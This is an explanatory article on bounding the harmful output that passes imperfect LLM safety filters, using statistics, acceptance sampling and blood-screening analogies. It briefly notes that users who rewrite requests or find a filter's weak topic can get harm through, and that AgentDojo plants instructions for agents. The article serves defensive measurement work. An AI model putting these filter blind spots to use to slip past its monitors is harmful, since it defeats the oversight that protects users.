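# Estimating and bounding the harmful outputs that pass an imperfect safety filter

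## What a safety filter leaves behind and how it is counted

A safety filter is a classifier that checks the outputs of a generative model, most often a large language model, before they reach the user. It gives each text output a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text more likely to be harmful. The system blocks the output if its score is above a threshold the operator set in advance, and releases it otherwise. Developers call such classifiers guard models or guardrails, and some of the best known, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are free to download.

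Filters of this kind mistakenly pass some harmful outputs that score low and block some harmless ones that score high. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful outputs but also more harmless ones. After choosing a threshold, an operator still needs to know how much harm remains in the released text, and measuring this requires several rates that are easy to confuse.

### Five rates

| Rate | Symbol | Definition | Question it answers |
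|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | π | share of outputs that are harmful before filtering | How often does the generator produce harm? |
| Miss rate | β | share of harmful outputs that the filter releases | How much of the harm gets past the filter? |
| False-alarm rate | α | share of harmless outputs that the filter blocks | How much legitimate use does the filter spoil? |
| Pass-through rate | πβ | share of all generated outputs that are both harmful and released | How much harm gets out per output generated? |
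| Residual rate | ρ | share of released outputs that are harmful | How likely is a released output to be harmful? |

(Terminology note: medical and machine-learning papers often give the complements instead. Sensitivity, or recall, is 1 − β, and specificity is 1 − α.)

The residual rate follows from the other rates:

ρ = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)(1 − α))

The residual rate is the pass-through rate divided by the share of all outputs, harmful or harmless, that the filter releases. A usable filter releases nearly everything, so this share is close to 1 and the two rates are almost equal. They differ more when a filter blocks a lot. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phone apps, bounds the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed, which is a pass-through rate. The paper describes a setting of 1% as ensuring that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions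 are harmful. If "autonomous actions" means the executed ones, that is a residual rate, and the formula does not bound it. If half of all actions were held back, a pass-through rate of 1% would mean that 2% of the executed actions were harmful.

A miss rate alone can't show how much harm gets through, because that also depends on how often harm arises. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes this argument about safety benchmarks in general. It treats a model's failure rate on a category of test prompts as a conditional probability and multiplies it by how often that category appears in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The product has the same form as πβ, and it gives a 1% failure rate far more weight in a common category than in a rare one.

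### A million outputs

Suppose a generator produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 0.1% are harmful. The filter has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Blocked | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The filter releases 989,060 outputs, 50 of them harmful, so the residual rate is 1 in 19,781. Without the filter it would have been 1 in 1,000. Dividing the same 50 by all 1,000,000 outputs, including those the filter blocked, gives a pass-through rate of 1 in 20,000.

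Only 950 of the 10,940 blocked outputs, or 8.7%, are harmful. The base rate of harm is so low that the 1% of 999,000 harmless outputs blocked by mistake far outnumber the 95% of 1,000 harmful outputs caught. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) presents a nearly identical case for deepfake warnings, in which 90% of attacks are caught and 8.3% of warnings are correct.

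Both figures change with the base rate, even if the filter stays the same. If 1% of outputs are harmful, 49% of the blocked outputs are harmful and the residual rate rises to about 1 in 2,000. If 0.01% are harmful, less than 1% of the blocked outputs are harmful and the residual rate falls to about 1 in 200,000.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect on financial data. Their detector flags economic announcements from sudden jumps in a futures price, and official calendars show which detections are real. On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, every candidate was a real announcement, so every detection had to be correct. On the first Fridays of each month, 82% of candidates were real and 91% of detections were correct. On a broad pool of business days, about 10% of candidates were real and 18% of detections were correct. Averaging the first two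 results would have predicted 95.5% for the third pool, while the base-rate formula, given that pool's own base rate and hit rate, predicted 17.7%. By the paper's counts, the hit rate also varied, from 90% of real announcements caught in the first pool to about two thirds in the other two.

The example's base rate of 100 per 100,000 is realistic, though near the top of the range measured in practice. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of disallowed content in ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Across nine categories, they range from 3.7 per 100,000 responses for self-harm to 110.2 for sexual content. The counts rely on another OpenAI model's labels and exclude business customers, developer access and conversations with attached files.

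A sensitivity of 95% at a 1% false-alarm rate is fairly optimistic. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports a fine-tuned safety classifier that caught 40.0% of harmful cases at that false-alarm rate, and only 13.8% when it reasoned before answering. At 40% sensitivity, the filter in the example releases 600 harmful outputs, about 1 in every 1,650 outputs it releases.

The miss rate also depends on the kind of harm. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of a curated set of violations, with a 9% false-alarm rate. On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an AI agent works with, it missed 46%, with a 10% false-alarm rate. A filter's published miss rate is therefore incomplete without a description of the inputs it was measured on.

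### Why rarity makes checking expensive

The operator in the example does not know that the filter released 50 harmful outputs, and reviewing the blocked outputs will not reveal them. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) notes that this is true of safety classifiers generally, because unsafe items that get through look like any other passed traffic and the classifier alone recovers none of them. To find them, somebody has to label released outputs, nearly all of which are harmless. A reviewer who reads 1,000 released outputs at random has about a 5% chance of finding any harmful ones, and reading 20,000 raises that chance to only 64%.

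How much can such a sample establish? The standard answer is the exact interval for a proportion, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Draw n released outputs at random, label them, and count the harmful ones; call the count x. The upper confidence bound u is the rate at which a count of x or lower would be just improbable enough to rule out. It solves

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) uᵏ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = δ

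where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The left side is the probability of finding x or fewer harmful outputs if the true rate is u. The right side, δ, is the risk of error that the operator accepts, 5% for a 95% bound. A lower bound comes from the mirror-image equation, with the sum running from x to n. The interval is exact in the sense that it uses the binomial distribution itself and not the usual bell-curve approximation, which breaks down when counts are near zero.

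The equation is simplest when there are no harmful outputs. With x = 0 it becomes (1 − u)ⁿ = δ, so u = 1 − δ^(1/n). For δ = 0.05, taking logarithms gives u ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − u) is about −u when u is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If none of n labelled outputs is harmful, the 95% upper confidence bound on the residual rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 20,000, the operator therefore needs about 60,000 labelled outputs, none of them harmful (59,914 by the exact formula). Reading them at one minute each takes 1,000 hours. If the sample contains one harmful output, the 3 rises to about 4.7, and the operator needs about 95,000 labels for the same claim. With two harmful outputs, it rises to 6.3, and the operator needs 126,000 labels.

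A sample of 60,000 is also unlikely to be free of harmful outputs unless the true rate is well below the rate the operator wants to rule out. With the filter in the example, such a sample would contain three harmful outputs on average, and the chance of finding none is about 5%. The true residual rate would have to be near 1 in 200,000 for a roughly three-in-four chance of finding none.

Some published bounds use the two-sided interval, which allots half of δ to each end. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) does this, so a clean sample gives an upper bound of about 3.7/n at 95% confidence. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) also uses two-sided intervals, with 50 sampled conversations for each test. A model that produces no dangerous answers in those 50 conversations still gets an upper bound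 of 7.1%.

The inputs also differ, and this difference matters more. Nazeri and colleagues' interval applies to repeated answers to one fixed prompt. Wang and colleagues sample conversations from a network of related questions built around a harmful request, such as one for help with a cyberattack. Both calculations are valid for their own source of samples, but neither gives the share of harmful outputs in ordinary traffic, which requires a sample of that traffic.

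OpenAI's study did sample such traffic, on a scale few others could match, but even that sample was too small to rule out very rare problems. Besides counting known problems, Williams and colleagues wanted to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. With about 700,000 sampled items, they could rule out only those that occurred at a rate above 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would put that limit at 1 in 233,000. Theirs was more cautious because they assumed that an audit would reliably notice a new problem only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they divided the 5% risk of error among as many as ten unknown problems. They also note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

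All these counts presuppose correct labels; when a judge model supplies them, the operator also has to correct for the judge's own errors.

### Miscalibrated scores

The filter has already scored every released output, and those scores could replace the labels if the classifier were calibrated. A classifier is calibrated when, among the outputs it scores at 0.1, one in ten is harmful, and likewise at every other score. The average score of the released outputs then equals the residual rate. Suppose that 980,000 of the released outputs in the example scored 0.00001 and the remaining 9,060 scored 0.0044. The expected number of harmful outputs is 9.8 + 39.9, or about 50, which is the correct number.

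Real guard models are miscalibrated, meaning their scores do not match observed frequencies. The usual measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by the classifier's confidence in its own verdict. For each bin, they calculate the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were correct. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

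*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for judging users' prompts and 11.4% for judging models' responses. Several models put most of their predictions at 90% to 100% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. Calibration was worse on prompts written to defeat safety training. WildGuard still classified these prompts well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of recall and precision) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%.

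Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen guard models in *Safety Reconstructed*. Average ECE ranged from 8.75%, for the model they had built themselves, to 25.77%. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 2% on one set of responses and 24% on a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The largest Qwen3Guard model was the best at ranking unsafe text above safe text, yet its average ECE was 13.84%.

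Blocking depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly calibrated classifier can still be a good filter with the right threshold. But the operator can no longer reliably estimate the residual rate by averaging the scores of the released outputs, because very small errors ruin that estimate. If those scores are too low by 0.001 on average, an estimate of 0.00005 corresponds to a true rate of 0.00105, which is 21 times as high. An ECE of 8.75% does not translate directly into an error of this kind, because it averages over all scores on benchmarks full of harmful text, but it gives no reason to trust a classifier's scores to the fifth decimal place.

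Recalibrating the scores on labelled data helps only while the traffic resembles that data. For example, if a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the outputs are harmful, a score of 0.1 means the odds that an output is harmful are 1 to 9. In traffic where 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, the same score means odds of about 1 to 9,000, assuming harmful and harmless outputs each look as they did in the test set. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that a classifier cannot, in general, be well calibrated for two samples with different base rates.

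Counting the filter's verdicts instead of averaging its scores does not solve the problem. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) calls this method "classify and count" and notes that it gives biased results under some changes in the data. In the million-output example, the filter flags 10,940 outputs, which gives an estimated base rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

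### What "guarantee" can mean

An operator can still use miscalibrated scores safely by choosing the threshold with a calibration set of labelled examples. Methods for doing this often come with a guarantee, which can mean at least three different things. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them. In both, the operator wants to keep an error rate R, such as the miss rate, within a limit ε. R depends on the threshold, and the threshold depends on which examples happen to be in the calibration set, so R varies from one calibration set to the next.

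The weaker guarantee, E[R] ≤ ε, holds on average over calibration sets. The stronger one, P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ, holds with high probability, so at most a share δ of calibration sets lead to a miss rate above ε. The two can differ widely. A method that produces a miss rate of 1% for nine calibration sets in ten and 41% for the tenth averages 5%, so it meets the weaker guarantee at ε = 5%. Yet an operator who calibrates once, as most do, has a one-in-ten chance of running a filter that misses 41% of the harm. Requiring a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% probability would exclude this method. The stronger guarantee requires a more cautious threshold and usually a larger calibration set.

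The bound in *CORA* holds on average, no matter how poorly calibrated the raw scores are. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which turns a general-purpose language model into a filter using only instructions, aims for a high-probability bound. The rule of three also gives a high-probability bound, because its 95% refers to the randomness in which sample is drawn.

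Both promises require the calibration examples and the future outputs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and they can all be treated as draws from the same source. Users who rewrite their requests until something gets past the filter break that condition. Each promise also covers only the type of error it specifies. When Schirmer and colleagues limited false alarms on a set of hostile conversations, the limit held, but the monitors using Llama Guard's scores caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations.

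The first two guarantees average over inputs. A filter with a miss rate of 1% may therefore miss every harmful output on some narrow topic, and a user who discovers that topic can return to it repeatedly. The third guarantee states that for every input in a specified set, the probability of releasing a harmful output is at most ε, regardless of who chooses the input or why. Sampling from traffic cannot establish this, because the sample may not include the worst input. It requires a proof, and the proofs so far tend to cover modest sets of inputs. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work that allows small changes to a given prompt's wording or numerical representation and proves that the model's output remains safe under all of them.

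## Factory inspection with inspectors who make mistakes

Factories had to judge large streams of items from a few checks long before software companies did. Dodge and Romig's *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) used probability theory to limit how much defective material reached a buyer while keeping inspection costs low. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) published the tables that the Bell telephone companies used to apply the method. Engineers call it acceptance sampling, and it is still in use. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Use of Process Oriented AOQL and LTPD Sampling Plans* (2023) covers both protections that the 1941 tables offered.

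### How a sampling plan works

A lot is a group of items from one source that an inspector accepts or rejects together. Dodge and Romig advised forming each lot from items produced under essentially the same conditions. On a conveyor line, that could mean an hour's or a day's production.

The inspector draws n items at random from a lot of N and counts the defective ones. If the count is no higher than a fixed acceptance number c, the inspector accepts the lot. Otherwise, the inspector checks every remaining item. In both cases, the inspector replaces any defective items found. This procedure is called rectifying inspection.

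The chance that a lot passes depends on its defect rate p. For lots from a steady process, it is

P(accept) = Σ (from k = 0 to c) C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

which is the sum that Clopper and Pearson used for their interval. A graph of P(accept) against p is the plan's operating characteristic curve. Buyers and sellers usually fix two points on it. The acceptable quality level is a low defect rate at which lots should nearly always pass, and the producer's risk is the chance that such a lot fails anyway. The rejectable quality level is a high defect rate at which lots should rarely pass, and the consumer's risk is the chance that one does. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% and 10% as the standard values for the two risks.

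In a plan with N = 1,000, n = 100 and c = 0, the chance of acceptance is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, so the acceptable level is 0.05% and the rejectable level is 2.3%. (At a consumer's risk of 5%, the rejectable level would be the rule of three's 3/n.) Lots between those levels may be accepted or rejected, and 37% of lots with a 1% defect rate pass. A slightly larger sample with a higher acceptance number separates good lots from bad ones much better. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example with n = 134 and c = 3, in which 97% of lots with a 1% defect rate pass, but only 8% of lots with a 5% defect rate do.

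Allowing a few defects in the sample can also save work. Dodge and Romig considered lots of 1,000 from a process that normally produced 0.45% defective items, and required a consumer's risk of 10% at a defect rate of 3%. Sampling 75 items and allowing no defects meets that requirement, but 29% of normal lots fail and need a full check, so inspectors examine 340 items per lot on average. Sampling 170 items and allowing two defects cuts the failures to 4% and the average to 205.

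A consumer's risk of 10% means that a lot at the rejectable quality level has a 10% chance of being accepted, not that 10% of accepted lots are bad. If a supplier sent only lots at that level, one in ten would pass, and every accepted lot would be bad. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the handbook of the US standards agency NIST, points out that the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide what to do with a lot, not to estimate its quality.

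### A ceiling on the average

In 1927 the Bell engineers added a second kind of protection, which limits the average defect rate of everything that leaves inspection. This average is the average outgoing quality, or AOQ. (Despite the name, a higher AOQ is worse.)

The formula takes two steps. A lot that fails leaves with no defects, because the inspector has checked every item and replaced the bad ones. A lot that passes still contains the defects among its N − n unchecked items, which number p(N − n) on average. Multiplying by the chance of passing and dividing by the lot size gives

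AOQ = P(accept) · p · (N − n)/N

For the plan with N = 1,000, n = 100 and c = 0, the results are as follows.

| Incoming defect rate | Chance of acceptance | Items inspected per lot, on average | Outgoing defect rate, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 186 | 0.08% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 455 | 0.27% |
| 1% | 37% | 671 | 0.33% |
| 2% | 13% | 881 | 0.24% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 995 | 0.03% |

As the incoming defect rate increases, the outgoing rate first rises, then falls because more lots fail and get a full check. Its maximum, the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL), is the highest average outgoing rate that any steady incoming rate can produce. With c = 0, setting the derivative of p(1 − p)ⁿ to zero puts the maximum at p = 1/(n + 1), here 0.99%, where the outgoing rate is 0.33%.

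Dodge and Romig's general approximation for the limit is y(1/n − 1/N), where y depends only on the acceptance number c. The value of y is 0.3679 for c = 0, 0.8408 for c = 1 and 1.372 for c = 2.

The limit holds only on average, like the weaker of the two guarantees that Schirmer and colleagues compared. Under the plan above, a lot with 1% defective items that passes inspection is still 1% defective afterwards, because its sample contained no defects to replace. A buyer who receives a single lot therefore needs to know the consumer's risk, while one who mixes many lots in a storeroom can rely on the AOQL.

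### When the inspector errs

The 1941 tables assume that inspection "never overlooks a defect". By the 1970s researchers were challenging this. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), a dissertation from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, argued that the assumption simplified the calculations but ignored considerable evidence that most inspection is error-prone.

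Suppose the inspector misses a share β of defective items and wrongly flags a share α of good ones. The apparent defect rate, meaning the share of items the inspector would flag, is then

p′ = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

(Terminology note: quality-control texts often use α and β for the producer's and consumer's risks. Here they keep their meanings as false-alarm rate and miss rate.)

The chance of acceptance now depends on p′ instead of p. To find the new outgoing rate, follow one defective item. With probability P(accept) · (N − n)/N, nobody checks it and it gets out. Otherwise somebody checks it, and it gets out with probability β. If every replacement is good, this gives

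AOQ = βp + (1 − β) · P(accept) · p · (N − n)/N

When β = 0, this formula is the same as Dodge and Romig's, except that false alarms can still lower P(accept). The next table applies the formula to the same plan, first with only a 5% miss rate and then with a 1% false-alarm rate added.

| Incoming defect rate | Outgoing, perfect inspector | Outgoing, 5% missed | Outgoing, 5% missed and 1% false alarms |
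|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.33% | 0.38% | 0.17% |
| 2% | 0.24% | 0.35% | 0.19% |
| 5% | 0.03% | 0.28% | 0.26% |
| 10% | almost 0 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 20% | almost 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% |

At high incoming rates, nearly every lot fails, so P(accept) approaches zero and only the first term, βp, remains. The outgoing rate then grows in proportion to the incoming rate, and the sampling plan no longer sets an upper limit on it. In the last column, the outgoing rate passes the old limit of 0.33% at an incoming rate of about 6.5%. Changing n or c cannot prevent this, because inspectors already check every item and still miss one defect in twenty.

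False alarms have the opposite effect at low incoming rates, because they make more lots fail and the extra checking removes real defects. But even a lot with no defects has only a 37% chance of passing, since any of the 100 sampled items may set off a false alarm. Inspectors therefore check an average of 671 items per defect-free lot instead of 100.

Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, found the same pattern for a plan with lots of 4,000, samples of 150 and an acceptance number of five. A 15% miss rate reduced the amount of inspection but raised the outgoing defect rate at every incoming rate they plotted, so the plan looked cheaper to run but protected the buyer less. A 1% false-alarm rate had the opposite effects on inspection and outgoing defects.

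The exact formula depends on what inspectors do with flagged items. Case, Bennett and Schmidt derived versions for nine different policies in 1975. For example, if inspectors discard flagged items without replacing them, the lot shrinks, and a fully checked lot has an outgoing rate of βp / (βp + (1 − p)(1 − α)). This is also the formula for a safety filter's residual rate, with p as the base rate. At an incoming rate of 20%, the outgoing rate is 1.25% instead of 1.00%.

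In 1985 Johnson, Kotz and Rodriguez derived probability distributions for sampling with inaccurate inspection, and in 1991 Johnson, Kotz and Wu published a book on the subject, *Inspection Errors for Attributes in Quality Control*. Despite this work, sampling plans still assume error-free measurement, which *Design of generalized fuzzy multiple deferred state (GFMDS) sampling plan for attributes* (2023) lists among their "blind assumptions".

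### From lots to model traffic

A safety filter checks every output, so it is more like the full check of a failed lot than the sampling that comes before it. Setting P(accept) to zero in the formula leaves βp, the share of outputs that are harmful and pass the filter. This share can rise as high as β. To get a ceiling like the factory's, an operator has to add a second inspection by sampling what the filter releases and acting on the result.

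The closest match to a factory lot of one day's production is a day's traffic. Accepting that lot would mean leaving the system as it is. Rejecting it is harder to define, because users have already read the replies, while the factory formula assumes that somebody can still check a failed lot and remove its defects before anyone receives it.

That is possible when outputs wait in a batch, as with synthetic training data or product descriptions awaiting publication. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) applies acceptance sampling to one such case, batches of labelled data. In a live chat service, the harmful outputs in a rejected lot have already reached users, so the AOQL does not apply. The operator can only change how later traffic is handled, perhaps by lowering the threshold, sending more outputs to human reviewers or withdrawing the model.

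A model version could also be treated as the lot. Testers would run it on n prompts before launch and release it if no more than c outputs were harmful. Rejection would then clearly mean holding the version back. But the lot consists of future outputs, which testers can't sample yet, so the test prompts have to stand in for users' future requests.

The version also has to stay the same after the test. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) checked this for commercial models by sending each of 70 prompts five times a day on two consecutive days. According to the paper, five identical runs rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run, so they do not show that a model is stable.

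When harm is rare, even the batch version requires a lot of review. Suppose an operator holds filtered outputs in lots of a million and wants an AOQL of 1 in 20,000. With c = 0, Dodge and Romig's approximation gives a sample of about 7,300 per lot. Showing that a single lot is below that rate would take 60,000 clean labels. The sample can be smaller because the AOQL limits only the average rate across lots, and because every failed lot is checked in full. If the incoming rate is itself 1 in 20,000, about 31% of lots fail. Reviewers must read all million outputs in each failed lot, which brings the average across all lots to about 311,000 outputs per lot.

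Even this assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would wrongly flag about 73 of the 7,300 sampled outputs, and practically every lot would fail. With a rate of 1 in 10,000, 52% of lots containing no harmful outputs would still fail. To keep c at zero, the operator would need to have every flagged output carefully reread before counting it.

The full check also needs a different inspector from the one that missed the harm. For critical components, Khan and Duffuaa describe repeat inspection, in which accepted items go through the whole inspection again. If each check missed 5% of defects independently, two checks would miss 0.25%. A classifier that always gives the same text the same score can't provide an independent second check, because at the same threshold it would pass every harmful output it passed before. A lower threshold would catch some of them,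 but only those that scored just below the old threshold.

Dodge and Romig also observed that the cost of fully checking failed lots pushed factories to find and fix the cause of the defects, so the long-term outgoing rate rarely exceeded half the AOQL. A filter doesn't bring this benefit automatically. The nearest equivalent is a rise in the share of outputs it blocks, but false alarms can hide that signal. In the earlier million-output example, doubling the base rate of harm would raise the share blocked from 1.09% to 1.19%. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1% would have the same effect with no increase in harm.

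### Clusters, jumps and disputed defects

The formula for P(accept) assumes that sampled items are independent, but harmful outputs tend to cluster because a user who finds a request that works will repeat it. Drawing single outputs at random from a finished lot largely solves this problem, since the chance of finding harm then depends on the number of harmful outputs and not on their position in the lot.

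However, reviewers often prefer to read whole conversations, which brings the problem back. Suppose a lot of a million outputs consists of 100,000 conversations with ten outputs each, and all 50 harmful outputs are in five of them. A random sample of 7,300 single outputs contains no harmful outputs 69% of the time. A random sample of 730 conversations has the same number of outputs but contains no harmful ones 96% of the time.

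If inspection is perfect, sudden jumps in the incoming defect rate have a limited effect. Dodge and Romig said their tables were safe to use whether or not quality was well controlled, because bad lots fail and are then checked in full. In the plan with lots of 1,000, even an opponent who chose the number of defects in every lot could raise the average outgoing defect rate only from 0.33% to about 0.35%.

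A fallible filter has no such protection. If an attack raised the share of harmful outputs from 0.1% to 5%, a filter with a 5% miss rate would go from releasing 1 harmful output per 20,000 generated to 1 per 400. The miss rate β would probably rise too, because attackers, unlike defective telephone parts, adapt by looking for the kinds of request that the filter misses.

Factory inspection assumes that everyone agrees on what a defect is, and this is the hardest assumption to carry over to safety filters. Dodge and Romig allowed for some judgement, such as comparing a part's finish with a standard sample, but a buyer and a seller could agree on the standard in advance. Reviewers of text can disagree about whether a medical answer is dangerous or a violent story is acceptable, even when they apply the same written policy. If two reasonable readings of a policy differ on 1 released output in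 1,000, the disagreement is 20 times as large as a residual rate of 1 in 20,000. Khan and Duffuaa recommend measuring inspectors' errors in well-designed experiments, but these experiments need items whose correct label is already known.

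## Blood screening and risks too small to sample

Blood services test donations for HIV, hepatitis B (HBV) and hepatitis C (HCV) and discard those that test positive, but a few infected donations still pass. JPAC's *Estimated residual risk for HBV, HCV and HIV* (2025), a statement from the UK blood services' joint advisory committee, estimates that HIV passes undetected in about 1 in 10 million donations. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 30 million retests with no positives, and the UK collects only about 1.7 million donations a year. The retests would also need a more sensitive test, because the original would probably miss the same donations. Grubyte, Urboniene and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence, incidence and residual risk of transfusion transmitted viruses*, call direct measurement impractical and sometimes impossible.

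Researchers instead estimate the misses from their main cause, which is that a newly infected donor carries too little virus for the tests to detect. The window period is the time when the donor's blood can infect a patient but still tests negative.

### Incidence times window

Let λ be the incidence, meaning the number of new infections per donor per year, and let w be the length of the window in years. At any moment, a share λw of donors is in the window. If donors give blood at times unrelated to when they became infected, the same share of donations is infected and missed:

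πβ = λw

The product is a pass-through rate, here practically equal to the residual rate, and it requires no separate measurement of π or β.

The incidence is estimated from repeat donors. A donor who tests negative at one donation and positive at a later one is called a seroconverter, and usually became infected between the two.

The window is the time the virus takes to grow from an infectious concentration to a detectable one. Vermeulen, Dickens and colleagues (2011), in *Hepatitis B virus transmission by blood transfusion*, calculated it for HBV in South Africa. They took 3.7 virus particles as the dose that infects half of recipients. A unit of red cells contains about 20 ml of plasma, so it carries that dose at about 0.19 particles per ml. Their test detects half of samples at 9.5 particles per ml, 51 times that concentration. The virus doubles every 2.56 days, so growing 51-fold takes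 5.7 doublings, or 14.5 days. Their full model, in which infectivity and detection both rise gradually, gives 15.3 days.

The same arithmetic shows how much testing pooled samples delays detection. The UK mixes samples from 24 donations and tests them together, which dilutes an infected sample 24-fold. The virus must then double another 4.6 times, which takes about 12 days, before the test can detect it. JPAC uses a 30-day window for HBV.

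### The UK estimate for HIV

From 2022 to 2024, the UK blood services tested 4,546,248 donations from repeat donors. Multiplying the number of donations by the average interval between them, about six months, gives 2,302,686 person-years of observation. Nine of these donors seroconverted for HIV. JPAC puts the window period, during which a test can miss a new infection, at nine days.

- λ = 9 / 2,302,686 = 0.39 per 100,000 person-years
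- w = 9 / 365 = 0.0247 years
- λw = 0.096 per million donations, or 1 in 10.4 million

First-time donors have no earlier donation to compare with, so JPAC estimates their incidence separately, at 0.45 per 100,000. That gives a risk of 0.11 per million. The overall risk, weighted by the number of donations from each group, is 0.10 per million.

JPAC's table gives this figure a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.17. (The accompanying text gives 0.04 to 0.28, which is the table's interval for first-time donors.) Nearly all of this width comes from the small number of seroconverters. An exact 95% interval for a count of nine is 4.1 to 17.1, which translates to 0.04 to 0.18 if the window is fixed at nine days. The published interval therefore seems to include little or no uncertainty about the window's length.

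A Canadian table, *Incidence rates and residual risks of transfusion-transmitted infection*, does include uncertainty in the window length. For 1990 to 1992, it gives an HIV window of 45 days (interval 34 to 55) and a risk of 1.43 per million (interval 0.58 to 3.25). The risk limits match the results of multiplying the low ends of the incidence and window intervals together and doing the same with the high ends, which is a cautious way to combine them.

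The UK figures also imply a miss rate, β. The tests caught 13 HIV-positive donations from repeat donors and, under the model, missed 0.44, so β is about 3%. They also caught 13 from first-time donors but missed only an estimated 0.05, so β is about 0.4%. The tests were the same for both groups, but β was higher for repeat donors because they had tested negative before, so their infections were mostly recent and more likely to be in the window. A first-time donor may have been infected for years.

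Estimates for different countries and periods use the same formula:

| Donors | New HIV infections | Person-years | Window | Risk per million donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1990–1992 | 10 | 861,414 | 45 days | 1.43 |
| Canada, 1999–2000 | 1 | 445,222 | 16 days | 0.10 |
| UK, 2022–2024 | 9 | 2,302,686 | 9 days | 0.10 |
| Borgou, Benin, 2023–2025 | 2 | 33,402 | 22 days | 3.61 |

The later Canadian figure equals the UK one but is based on a single infection and has an interval of 0 to 0.82. AABB's *Canadian Blood Services Releases 2024 Surveillance Report* (2025) gives a Canadian HIV risk of 1 in 13.2 million for 2024.

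The Benin figures come from *Residual risk of HIV, HBV, and HCV transmission through blood transfusion*, which puts the HBV risk there at 1 in 1,862 donations. That is about 590 times the UK figure for repeat donors. Benin's HBV window of 56 days is less than twice the UK's, so nearly all of the difference comes from higher incidence.

When infections are this rare, a handful of donors can change the estimate. The UK estimate for HIV doubled from 0.05 to 0.10 per million after six repeat donors seroconverted in 2024, compared with the usual two or three a year. In 2025 only one repeat donor showed signs of a recent infection with any of the three viruses. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Safe Supplies 2025* (2026) estimates that the tests will miss one HIV window donation every eight years. JPAC had previously expected one in up to six years.

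### Shortening the window

Older HIV tests mainly detected antibodies, which the body takes weeks to produce. Nucleic acid testing (NAT) detects the virus's genetic material. US blood banks introduced it in 1999, and it cut the HIV window from 22 days to about 10 to 15, according to the CDC report *HIV Transmission Through Transfusion*.

Stramer, Glynn and colleagues (2004), in *Detection of HIV-1 and HCV Infections among Antibody-Negative Blood Donors*, give modelled risks for repeat donors with and without NAT. With NAT, the risk fell from 1 in 276,000 to about 1 in 2 million for HCV, and from 1 in 1.5 million to about 1 in 2 million for HIV. The risk fell more for HCV because its antibodies take longer to appear. Among infected donors followed after NAT detected them, antibodies took a median of 35 days to appear for HCV and 11.5 days for HIV.

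The new test also provided a way to check the model. If the old and new risk estimates are both right, their difference is the share of donations that NAT should catch and the older tests should miss. That difference is about 0.2 per million for HIV and 3.1 per million for HCV. Over three years and nearly 40 million donations, NAT caught 0.18 per million among repeat donors for HIV (95% interval 0.06 to 0.43) and 2.8 per million for HCV (2.1 to 3.6). Stramer and colleagues also report that their findings agreed with the models' predictions.

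Follow-up supported the assumed cause. All eight HIV-infected donors who enrolled developed antibodies within six weeks, so the older tests had missed their infections because they were new. Of 67 donors with HCV, 55 developed antibodies. The window model does not account for three others, who still had none after periods ranging from a year and a half to more than three years.

This is good evidence for the part of the window that NAT closed, but weaker evidence for the remaining days, because no routine test can detect infections then.

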